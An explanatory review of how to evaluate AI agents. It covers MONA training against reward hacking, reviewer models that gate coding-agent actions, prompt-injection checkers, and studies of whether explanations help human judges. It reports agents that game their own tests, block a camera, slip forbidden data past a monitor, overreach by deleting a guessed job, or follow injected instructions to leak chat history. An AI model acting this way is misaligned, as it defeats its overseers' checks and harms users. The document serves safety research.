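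An agent trained this way can still outperform the evaluator. Farquhar and colleagues analysed the case where the approval score for an action equals the future reward an expert would earn by taking over after it. They proved that an agent trained perfectly on this score does at least as well as the expert in every situation. The expert's choice is always among the agent's options, so the agent departs from it only for an action with a higher score. For example, an expert might habitually make a move worth 0.60 but, when asked, recognise that another is worth 0.65. An imitator copies the habit, whereas a MONA agent plays the better move. The proof requires accurate approval scores, which are hard for a human evaluator to give.

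### Why approval may use explanations but not outcomes

The evaluator can base approval on almost any kind of forecast, including advice from other AI models, a prediction market or a research project. Farquhar and colleagues also allow the agent to explain why its action is a good idea before the evaluator decides. They rule out approval based on the action's eventual outcome, because scoring early steps after seeing how the task ends would let later rewards reinforce those steps through the approval score. An explanation doesn't have this effect. If an action would work for reasons the agent can't explain, it gets no extra approval for working.

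Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting agents explain themselves can make hacking within a single step more likely. In their analysis, ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the immediate result of its action and its score for the current step. A misleading explanation affects the current score, so MONA doesn't discourage it.

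The ban on outcomes still allows the evaluator to look at an action's immediate result. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, later recommended showing the evaluator of a computer-using agent what each action does to the screen, because this seemed safe and would prevent many silly mistakes.

Farquhar and colleagues described six ways of constructing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

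| What approval depends on | What follows |
|---|---|
| Whether the action would help the evaluator finish the task themselves | Training cannot reward plans the evaluator couldn't carry out |
| How useful the evaluator expects the action to be if the agent continues | The evaluator has to judge a plan but need not be able to devise it |
| A forecast by a more capable predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
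| The result when the evaluator actually finishes the task | The agent may nudge the evaluator into completing a hack |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulation | Only hacks that depend on details missing from the simulation lose their reward |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in reality | The method is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Dai's test, in which the evaluator imagines having had the idea, belongs near the top of the table. Farquhar and colleagues expected the second method to be right in many cases, since judging a plan is easier than producing one, and used it in their main experiments. They also tried something close to the fourth method, in which a fixed model finished the task after the agent's first step and the result served as the approval score. The agent learned to steer the fixed model, and the hacking returned.

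An evaluator who scores actions without seeing their outcomes can still predict those outcomes wrongly. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, raised this objection from the alignment researcher Richard Ngo in an interview with David Lindner, a co-author of *MONA*. In Ngo's example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the evaluator approves because they imagine the finished book selling well. They don't realise that it will be propaganda for AI. The agent then earns a high score for the first step of a bad plan, even though it was trained to look only one step ahead.

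### Experiments with evaluators that miss things

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. The two methods used the same scores for each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first environment, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. The program's score depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. A second model scored the tests, giving 1 point to a test with a valid input and a correct answer and 0.3 to a test with only one of these. Its instructions did not require it to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The agent could therefore write ten tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that always returned that answer.

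The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. In an invented example, thorough tests score 0.9 and the agent's program passes 70% of them, while easy tests score 0.8 and the program passes them all. The totals are 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 for thorough tests and 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08 for easy ones, so ordinary training favours the easy tests. MONA favours the thorough tests because it bases the choice of tests only on the tests' own weighted scores, 0.09 and 0.08.

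Across ten runs of each method, agents trained in the ordinary way earned higher measured rewards than MONA agents but wrote worse programs, which did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Both kinds of agent tried the hack during training, so MONA did not succeed merely because its agents never found it. The setting was somewhat artificial, however, because the researchers told Gemini, which was already good at such problems, to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

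Filan questioned whether MONA was what prevented the hack. If the scoring model had judged only correctness, easy and thorough tests would have scored the same, and MONA would have given the agent no reason to prefer thorough ones. Lindner said the scoring model probably gave somewhat higher scores to more comprehensive tests, and that this was probably the main reason the hack didn't appear. The researchers had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner thought this scoring was realistic, because a person who couldn't judge the tests perfectly would still find it odd to see the same case over and over. With MONA, evaluators therefore don't need to detect the hack, but its first step must look at least slightly worse to them than an honest alternative.

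In the second environment, which involved loan applications, ordinary training taught the agent to get forbidden information past a monitor, and MONA did not.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects this. Each box in the hole adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. The agent can hack the task by blocking the camera with a box, which lets it push both boxes in. If the intended route takes 10 moves and the hack takes 25 (invented numbers), they score 0.90 and 1.75, so ordinary training leads to the hack. For MONA, the researchers computed approval from a policy that does the task as intended. Blocking the camera gets less approval because it uses moves without bringing the intended result closer. MONA training also replaced the hack with the intended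 behaviour when the researchers started with an agent that always hacked.

In the same grid, the researchers also varied the quality of the approval and the number of steps that training looked ahead. Adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable at the task. Looking several steps ahead restored good performance, but looking too far ahead brought back the hack. When blocking the camera took more boxes, training could safely look further ahead. Developers of a real agent would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

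### Approval from a learned model

The grid experiments computed approval from a known correct policy, which real tasks don't provide. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a learned score instead. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack, and approval was the first minus the second. Heath is an independent researcher whose paper has not been peer reviewed, while Farquhar and colleagues published theirs at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

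| Training method | Hacks | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with computed approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from data released with the original study and did not repeat the training. The 91.5% is also not the share of training runs that go wrong. In Farquhar and colleagues' neural-network experiments, one of three ordinary runs never learned the hack.

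The last row comes from a small pilot. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. Heath makes this point too, and suggests that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything coherent. The classifiers also learned from examples of both intended and hacked behaviour, so the set-up assumed that somebody could tell the two apart, although MONA is most valuable when nobody can.

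### Performance and safety

A well-known example from Go shows what an agent might lose under the rule. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because the people giving approval would have thought it a mistake. Ordinary reinforcement learning could safely reward it because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward is less reliable, a baffling move that scores well may be a discovery or a hack, and the evaluator may be unable to tell which. An explanation would have helped if the program had been able to show the experts a continuation they could check.

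The experiments don't measure this kind of loss. In each environment, the strategy the evaluator failed to understand was a hack, so giving it up reduced the measured reward but not the true value. A fair estimate of the loss would need tasks in which some strategies the evaluator doesn't understand are good. Team members later said they had tried more realistic settings but found it hard to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models at the time.

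In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA yet. They thought developers could still find and correct most reward hacking in the systems of the time, and that closer monitoring was the better first response. They recommended MONA for cases where developers trust neither their outcome measure nor their ability to detect every failure, and where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

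Careful scoring also takes a lot of computation. Christiano argued in his exchange with Dai that an evaluator that takes ten times as much computation to run as the agent is practical if it scores fewer than one in ten of the agent's actions. He added that even a tenfold slowdown might be a small drawback compared with giving up reinforcement learning altogether. If most actions go unscored, the agent has less feedback to learn from, and Dai asked whether it could keep up with agents trained on simple rewards that are easy to compute.

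Developers can recover some performance by letting the agent do more in each step, since MONA leaves it free to plan within a step. But the evaluator then has more to judge, and the agent may be able to complete a hack within a single step. In the programming environment, agents sometimes wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty of 0.002 per character, which for a 500-character program cancels the full reward for passing every test. They advise developers to make each step no larger than the evaluator can judge accurately. They expect this may be a severe restriction for agents far more capable than people, and they don't know how short the steps would have to be.

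## Checking the stated purpose against the principal's goals

An evaluator who gives unexplained actions low scores still has to decide how to score the explained ones. Without a justification, the evaluator has one question to answer: is the action good for the principal? For an opaque action, they can't answer it. A justification lets them ask four narrower questions instead:

1. Would the principal endorse the stated purpose?
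2. Does the action serve that purpose?
3. Does the action contain anything that the purpose does not require?
4. Are the factual claims in the justification true?

This division is a convenience for working through cases, not an established rubric. It helps because each question requires different knowledge. The first requires knowing the principal, which evaluators often do even when they know little about the technique. The second may take expertise, but a cheap trial of the action can replace it. No such trial is available for the particle accelerator whose physics nobody can follow. The third is usually the hardest, because the evaluator has to establish that something is absent. The fourth takes records and measurements.

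### A nightly data job

Suppose a retailer runs a job every night that turns the day's sales into reports. It starts at 1 a.m. and takes six hours, but the shops need the reports by 6.30. A manager asks an agent to speed up the job. The evaluator is a colleague who knows what the reports are for but not how databases work internally. The agent proposes two changes and justifies each one (the figures are invented).

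Change (a) raises a memory setting that the evaluator has never heard of. According to the agent, the job sorts 40 million rows, and the database allows each sort only 4 megabytes of memory and does the rest on disk, which is slow. Allowing 2 gigabytes while the job runs should shorten the job to about four hours and leave the reports unchanged.

Change (b) switches off audit logging, the database's record of who read or altered which data. The agent says this will make the job finish 50 minutes sooner, because the database spends that long writing these records.

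The evaluator starts with (a). The manager obviously wants the reports sooner. A technician runs the job twice on a copy of last night's data, once with each memory setting. The new setting cuts the time to 4 hours 10 minutes, and the two sets of reports are identical. The evaluator then confirms that the setting applies only while the job runs and that the server has 2 gigabytes to spare, so other programs won't slow down. The evaluator still can't explain how a database sorts rows, but has a reasonable answer to every question.

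Change (b) has the same purpose, and the same kind of trial confirms that it saves 50 minutes. But it fails on the third question, because the shops can have their reports on time without the company losing its record of who touched the sales data. The evaluator doesn't need to understand database internals to see this. They only need to know why the company keeps the record.

| Question | (a) Raise the memory setting | (b) Switch off audit logging |
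|---|---|---|
| Would the principal endorse the purpose? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the action serve it? | Yes, it saves 1 hour 50 minutes | Yes, it saves 50 minutes |
| Does it contain anything the purpose does not require? | Nothing found | Yes, the company loses its record of access |
| Are the claims true? | Yes | Yes |
| Score out of 10 | 8 | 1 |

The evaluator bases the score for (b) on its worst answer. If each good answer earned one point instead, (b) would get three out of four, and an agent could offset a harmful extra with a real benefit and accurate figures.

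The manager's purpose was to have the reports by 6.30, and (a) achieves that alone. The agent might object that its speed-up does require switching off the log, because the 50 minutes are saved by not writing it, but the manager doesn't need that speed-up to meet the deadline. Without (a), there would be a trade-off, and an honest statement of purpose would be "finish sooner by giving up the audit record". The evaluator would then have to put the first question to the manager, who may have a legal duty to keep the record.

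The third question is harder to answer when a side effect is less obvious. Some databases have a setting that confirms a save before the data has reached the disk. This makes jobs faster, and the reports come out the same in any trial without a power cut. An evaluator who tested that setting as they tested (a) would approve it. They can reduce this risk by making the agent state what each change gives up and checking the answer against the database's manual. The remaining risk is why (a) gets 8 and not 10.

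### Justifications that someone can check

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) recommends a format for recording decisions in work delegated to AI agents, which is the nearest thing to a published rubric. Each record gives the options considered, the recommendation, the rationale, the agent's confidence with its reasons, and a falsifier. The falsifier is the evidence or change of circumstances that would lead the agent to revise the recommendation. For (a), it might be that the new setting would make no difference because the sorts already fit in memory, which a technician can look up in a minute.

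The list of options helps with the third question. If the agent had to record the alternatives to (b), one would be to change the memory setting and keep the log. The format has no separate entry for whose purpose the decision serves, so the evaluator still has to ask the first question.

In an example from Lumbroso, checking a factual claim was enough to catch a mistaken recommendation. He maintains a widely used tool that frees disk space on the machines that test software. A draft record recommended turning one of the tool's options off by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had been off by default since 2022, so the recommendation was withdrawn, and the record now includes both the mistake and the correction. Lumbroso claims only that a recommendation with a stated basis gives people something to check, not that the format caused the discovery.

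He also accepts that an agent seeking approval may fill in the rationale with plausible text. To test for this, he proposes that a second reader use the record to predict what the agent would choose if the circumstances changed. Someone then gives the changed task to the same model, without the record, and compares its choice with the prediction. For example, if the record for (a) makes the choice depend on spare memory, the agent should stop recommending 2 gigabytes when the server has only 1 gigabyte to spare. If it still recommends 2 gigabytes, the stated condition may not have influenced the original choice, or the model may give different answers on different runs. Lumbroso therefore treats a mismatch as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the rationale was false. His paper argues for the format but has no controlled evidence that it improves decisions.

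### Where the goals are written down

To answer the first and third questions, the evaluator needs a statement of what the principal wants. The request provides only part of this, since requests are short. The manager asked for a faster job and didn't mention the audit log, because most people wouldn't think they had to.

Standing instructions fill some of the gaps. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who use coding agents at work. One called the file of basic agent instructions kept with the code "the most important asset" and said he was constantly improving it. Another kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others left the default settings alone. The developers also found it hard to know how much to write down. One told her agent to use Python even when this seemed obvious to her. Others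 found that agents overlooked constraints when a plan left out details.

AI companies publish general statements of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These apply to every customer, so an evaluator can't use them to determine whether this retailer needs its audit log. The rules that companies give to automated reviewers are closer to what the evaluator needs.

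Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate reviewer model that allows or blocks actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before they run. One part of the reviewer's instructions is fixed and covers how to work out what an action really does and what the user has authorised. Customers can edit the other three parts, which define which systems count as their own, which actions to block, and which exceptions to allow. By default there are more than twenty blocking rules, including a group on changes that make a system harder to monitor or defend, such as disabling logging. The default rules therefore cover change (b), even if the retailer wrote nothing about audit logs.

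OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. The reviewer is meant to block "broad or persistent security weakening", among other things, and both companies and individual users can supply their own policy. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* also shows rules with justifications written by people. For example, the rule that lets Codex view proposed code changes on GitHub is justified on the grounds that this access is read-only. An administrator who later wants to widen the rule can see why it was safe.

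Besides rules, a reviewer needs a default for cases the principal never mentioned. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at the company, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had not authorised the agent to guess which job to cancel, and the job could have belonged to someone else.

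This default is a strict answer to the third question, and applying it to every action would be a nuisance. Anthropic exempts actions that only read or search files, as well as edits inside the project folder, which people can review and undo. The default therefore covers only actions with more potential for harm.

### Feedback on the purpose as well as the behaviour

Principals often discover that they left something out of their instructions only when an agent fills the gap wrongly. Correcting the agent's behaviour afterwards may come too late, and an agent can also behave well for a purpose the principal would reject. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, describes a method that collects feedback on both the agent's behaviour and its purpose.

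In one example, a self-driving car learns from recorded drives, some of which people have ranked above others. In every recording that includes a dog, a person is walking it. The car's software has to infer a reward function, a formula that scores situations and so represents the car's goal. Four candidates fit the recordings equally well: stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. People want the third, but a car with the second behaves correctly until it meets a dog without a person.

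In the method, called REVEALE, the car explains its score for a recorded situation by showing how much each feature contributed. For a person walking two dogs, a car with the second candidate might give a weight of 0.5 to the combination of pedestrian and dogs, 0.25 to the pedestrian and only 0.15 to the dogs. The car would have stopped, but a critic, either a person or a program, can see from the low weight on dogs that something is wrong. The critic rejects the explanation, the car produces another from a different candidate, and the critic picks the better of the two.

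The software then updates its beliefs about the reward function R, using the ranked recordings D and the critic's feedback C:

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) · P(D | R) · P(R)

P(R) is how plausible R was at the start, and P(D | R) is how well R accounts for the ranked recordings. In the simplest version, P(C | R) is zero for any reward function whose explanations conflict with the critic's feedback and the same positive number for all the others. Each piece of feedback therefore eliminates reward functions that the recordings could not distinguish from the others.

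For reward functions that are weighted sums of features, each ranked pair of randomly generated explanations halves the remaining ambiguity. Removing x% of the ambiguity therefore takes log₂(1 / (1 − x/100)) pairs, so four are enough for 90% and seven for 99%. Mahmud and colleagues report that in five small test environments, the method predicted which of two courses of action people would prefer better than learning from the rankings alone did. It also led to safer behaviour in most of the environments.

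Two features of the set-up make the critic's work easier. The software calculates each explanation directly from the reward function, so the explanation can't misreport it, whereas an agent that writes its own justifications might. Mahmud and colleagues also assume that the critic can recognise good reasoning. In the simplest version, a single mistaken verdict would permanently rule out the correct reward function.

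The same idea applies to the data job. The agent might propose only the memory setting one night and give its purpose as "minimise the running time, whatever it takes". The manager would be happy with the action but should still object to the purpose, and could do so before the agent considers the audit log.

### Checking each step against the request

An agent may take hundreds of steps in a session, too many for a person to ask four questions about each one. Developers have built systems in which a second model checks each step against the user's request. Much of this work defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.

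*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking whether an agent's step serves the user's task, rather than whether it looks harmful. The system first lists the tasks in the user's messages. It then extracts every instruction from the agent's messages and its tools' output, and a language model scores from 0 to 1 how much each instruction contributes to each task. If the user wants to book a meeting room, a step that looks up free rooms gets a high score even though it books nothing. If an instruction's scores add up to zero, the system alerts the agent and reminds it of the user's tasks. It also blocks tool calls that fail the check.

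The material an agent reads can legitimately contain tasks. A user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list that includes "pay electricity bill" wants the agent to pay the bill. The checker therefore can't discard all instructions in that material, and has to judge each one against what the user asked for.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of security tools that Meta uses and has released publicly. One of them, AlignmentCheck, compares an agent's whole sequence of actions and reasoning with the user's stated objective. In the paper's example, an AI travel agent reads a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to another server. AlignmentCheck should stop the agent when it begins to summarise the chat history, because this has nothing to do with planning a trip.

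Both groups used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks.

| Checker and agent | Attacks that succeed, without and with the checker | User tasks completed, without and with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Task Shield, GPT-4o | 47.7% → 2.1% | 50.1% → 69.8% (during attacks) |
| Task Shield, GPT-4o-mini | 27.2% → 2.2% | 49.9% → 54.5% (during attacks) |
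| AlignmentCheck, recorded runs of ten models | 17.6% → 2.9% | 47.7% → 43.1% (no attack) |

The figures for the two checkers are less comparable than they look. Task Shield worked with a live agent, which could return to the user's task after a warning. This probably explains why agents completed more tasks with it than without it. Chennabasappa and colleagues applied AlignmentCheck to recordings, where the agent could not try again after a false alarm, so a successful run became a failure. Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield only once per task, on one benchmark and one family of models, and warn that attackers could adapt to it.

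These results also come from a fairly easy version of the problem. An instruction to send someone's chat history to a stranger does nothing for a holiday booking, so it fails the second question. Change (b) in the data job does make the job faster, so it passes that question, and a checker that blocks only instructions with a total contribution of zero would probably let it through.

Anthropic tested its reviewer on this harder case, in which the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user authorised. The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is tuned to block when in doubt. The second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. Together, the two stages missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent overreached, compared with 5.7% of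 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The four questions can shift an evaluator's task from understanding the technique to judging what the principal wants, but that can also be difficult.

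The comparison is even harder when an agent delegates work to other agents. A subagent gets its task from the first agent, so the task looks authorised to a reviewer that watches only the subagent. For example, if the first agent told a subagent to switch off audit logging, the subagent would be following its instructions. Anthropic therefore also runs the check when the first agent delegates the task, while the reviewer can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It runs another check when the subagent returns its results, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it.

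### Reasons attached to permission requests

Ordinary users are most likely to see an agent's justification in a permission request. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an environment that limits what its commands can reach. OpenAI instructs it to include a justification when it asks to run a command outside the sandbox, so the person deciding sees the command and the reason together.

An automated reviewer may do better without seeing the agent's stated reason. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's messages or tool results. Anthropic removed the agent's messages so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. It removed the tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions.

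Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, but the reviewer then did worse on the overreaching actions. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so the user's messages were evidently its most important input.

This is evidence against showing a reviewer everything the agent writes, but it doesn't show whether justifications help with opaque actions. Anthropic reports the combined effect of the agent's messages and the tool results, so either could be the cause. The messages were also running commentary rather than short justifications with testable claims. Without an explanation, a reviewer can usually recognise the danger in deleting files or overwriting shared code, but it might miss the danger in an unfamiliar memory setting.

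Anthropic's reviewer isn't given tool results, so if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't check whether the agent found it in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation. OpenAI's reviewer can check because it is typically given tool results, along with the user's messages and the updates the agent has shown the user. However, this also exposes it to more text that an attacker or the agent could have written to influence it.

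OpenAI limits the agent's influence in other ways. Cunningham (2026), *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, describes a change to the Codex software. When the agent tries to rerun a command that a restriction has blocked, the software gives the reviewer the real reason for the retry instead of the agent's justification. OpenAI also watches for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer, and stops a session automatically after repeated refusals.

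Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a comparison of the two products, but it provides little evidence about whether a reviewer should see the agent's account, because most of the difference seems to come from the agents. Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 prompt injection attempts. None succeeded against the Claude models it tested with Anthropic's reviewer, which sees less than OpenAI's, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer. With no reviewer, an average of 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

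A reviewer that blocks too much does less harm than it might seem, because a refusal need not end the work. When Anthropic's reviewer blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent can look for a safer route. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. In the data job, an agent that was not allowed to switch off the log might propose changing the memory setting instead.

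People are not a strong alternative to an automated reviewer when they have to decide command by command. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission requests, though that figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it sees. In a more informative test, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and Anthropic's research vendor replaced one permission request partway through each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% of the time after fifty or more requests.

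In this study, Anthropic evaluated its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that constant requests wear people down but pointed out that the reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Users are much more demanding about plans, and reject 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan sets out what the agent is trying to achieve and how, so users can compare it with their own goals. A request to run one command gives them much less to compare. The rejection rate may mean that people find it easier to check an agent's purpose when they see a whole plan, but they may also reject plans because they want something different or have thought of something better.

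Approving a plan helps only if the agent follows it. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often assumed it would. One said he looked only at the plan and the final result and did not care what the agent did in between. Another skimmed the agent's reasons and its summary to see that it "did the right thing based on what it said". This tests whether the account is consistent, but not whether it is true or complete. Most never actively followed the agent's reasoning while it worked. Some were far stricter, and one read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system.

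Several of the developers trusted the agent more when they didn't understand the work. One said she usually had to trust the model when a change used a library she didn't know. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. A checkable justification would be most useful in these cases, because the person can't judge the action directly. The interviews took place in mid-2025, 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company, and most gave their agents small tasks, so habits may differ elsewhere.

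Several developers also treated passing tests as proof that the agent's work was correct. A developer with all these habits would still miss the problem with change (b), because it fits a plan to "reduce database overhead", its stated reason is accurate, and the reports pass every test.

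## Whether explanations make evaluators more accurate

An explanation may help an evaluator find a fault, such as the missing audit log in change (b), or it may persuade them that there is none. Researchers have tested which effect is stronger by having people judge the same AI outputs with and without an explanation. Most of these outputs are answers to questions, because experimenters can check answers against a key, whereas people may disagree about how good an agent's action is.

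### Accuracy on good and bad outputs

An average can hide what an explanation does. Let p be the share of AI outputs that are correct, a₁ the evaluator's accuracy on the correct outputs, and a₀ their accuracy on the incorrect ones. Then:

overall accuracy = p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀

Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators without explanations accept 70% of good outputs and reject 60% of bad ones. Explanations make them more likely to accept any output, so they now accept 80% of good outputs but reject only 40% of bad ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the evaluators' overall accuracy rises from 69% to 76%, and the explanations seem to work. If the AI is right half the time, accuracy falls from 65% to 60%. In this example, explanations improve overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than two thirds of the time, but evaluators miss a larger share of its mistakes however often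 it is right.

For an evaluator of agents, a₀ often matters more, because one dangerous command that gets through may do more harm than several needless refusals. Researchers use the term over-reliance for cases where people do worse on the AI's mistakes with its help than alone.

### Earlier research and the argument about checking

Much of the older evidence comes from AI systems that advise people on single decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that Bansal and colleagues (2021) found explanations made people agree more with an AI's recommendations, whether or not the AI was right. It also reports a similar result from Kim and colleagues (2025) for language models and general-knowledge questions. In that study, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on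 wrong ones.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) were more hopeful in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite it among work that treats over-reliance as a reasonable response to the effort of thinking. If an action saves two minutes but would take an hour to check, a reviewer will probably just accept it. On this view, an explanation should help if it makes checking easier, so one that takes an hour to read should not.

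Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, generalized this to explain why the results had been so inconsistent. They argued that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that neither a clear account of the AI's reasoning nor an interpretable model is enough. They added that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

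The Sudoku agent's full grid passes this test, but a long description of a pattern learned from a million intrusions fails it because the engineer reading it still can't tell whether the pattern means anything.

### Problems the judges could not solve

Palod and colleagues wanted judges who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves, which is roughly the position of an evaluator scoring an action they don't understand. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. Each person judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

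One group of about 25 people saw only the answers. Other groups of the same size each saw the answers with one addition: R1's chain of thought, a summary of it, or an argument for the answer written afterwards by a different model. The argument is the closest of these to a justification.

People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones, so they were close to guessing. With the argument, they accepted 74.0% of the right answers and 58.0% of the wrong ones. With the chain of thought, they accepted 75.0% of the right answers and 54.0% of the wrong ones.

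Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and raise acceptance regardless of correctness. Their figures are more favorable to the explanations than that conclusion. The chain of thought did not change acceptance of wrong answers. The argument raised it by 3.8 points, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is about four judgments and could easily be chance. The increases for right answers were three to four times as large, though they are also uncertain with so few participants.

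Even with explanations, the judges were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without an explanation, they were 1.1 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. The argument raised this ratio to 1.3, and the chain of thought raised it to 1.4. In the earlier worked example, the distinguisher's ratio was almost 3, so a distinguisher as weak as these judges would benefit far less from asking for reasons.

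Explanations helped only on problems that people couldn't answer at once. On problems they thought they might solve with more time, their accuracy was 47.4% with the answer alone, 61.0% with the argument and 61.7% with the chain of thought. On problems they said they couldn't solve, the figures were 46.7%, 51.2% and 58.9%. On problems they said they could answer at once, they scored 80.0% with the answer alone, and none of the explanations improved on that. These subgroups are small, but the pattern is encouraging because evaluators need explanations only for actions they don't already understand.

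People were poor judges of which explanations had helped them. In 83.0% of cases, they said the written argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. But a different model had written the argument, after the answer already existed. When people found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly, apparently because reasoning that made no sense to them led them to doubt wrong answers.

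Users rated the argument highest, so a developer who chose the form of explanation by user ratings would have picked the one that did worst on wrong answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a related problem with flattery, in which sycophantic models endorse what users say more often than other people would, and users prefer and trust the models more for it.

### Evidence without the AI's conclusion

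Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the parts of an explanation more finely. They asked members of the public to judge whether single sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate, and let them search the web themselves. An AI fact-checker had already split each sentence into claims, searched for sources, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict. The researchers could show the judges any part of this output and hide the rest.

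The AI was right on 87.7% of the full set of 1,918 sentences, and people were right on 75.1%. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and unaided people did better. The researchers compared ten groups of about 72 people each, one with no help and nine with different kinds of help.

Search results and quotations worked best. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people with this evidence judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

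Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, the highest of any group. But when the AI was wrong, this group did significantly worse than people with no help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Warnings that the AI's output might be misleading didn't prevent the drop in accuracy. Search results alone, without selected quotations, made no difference, perhaps because people ignored them.

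Among the recent studies, this comparison most strongly supports Fok and Weld's argument. A person can look up a quotation from a web page and compare it with the sentence, while the AI's reasoning is mostly its own interpretation of the quotation. However, Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, and the AI may have found good evidence and then misread it. Some of the help people got on sentences where the verdict was wrong may therefore have come from good evidence.

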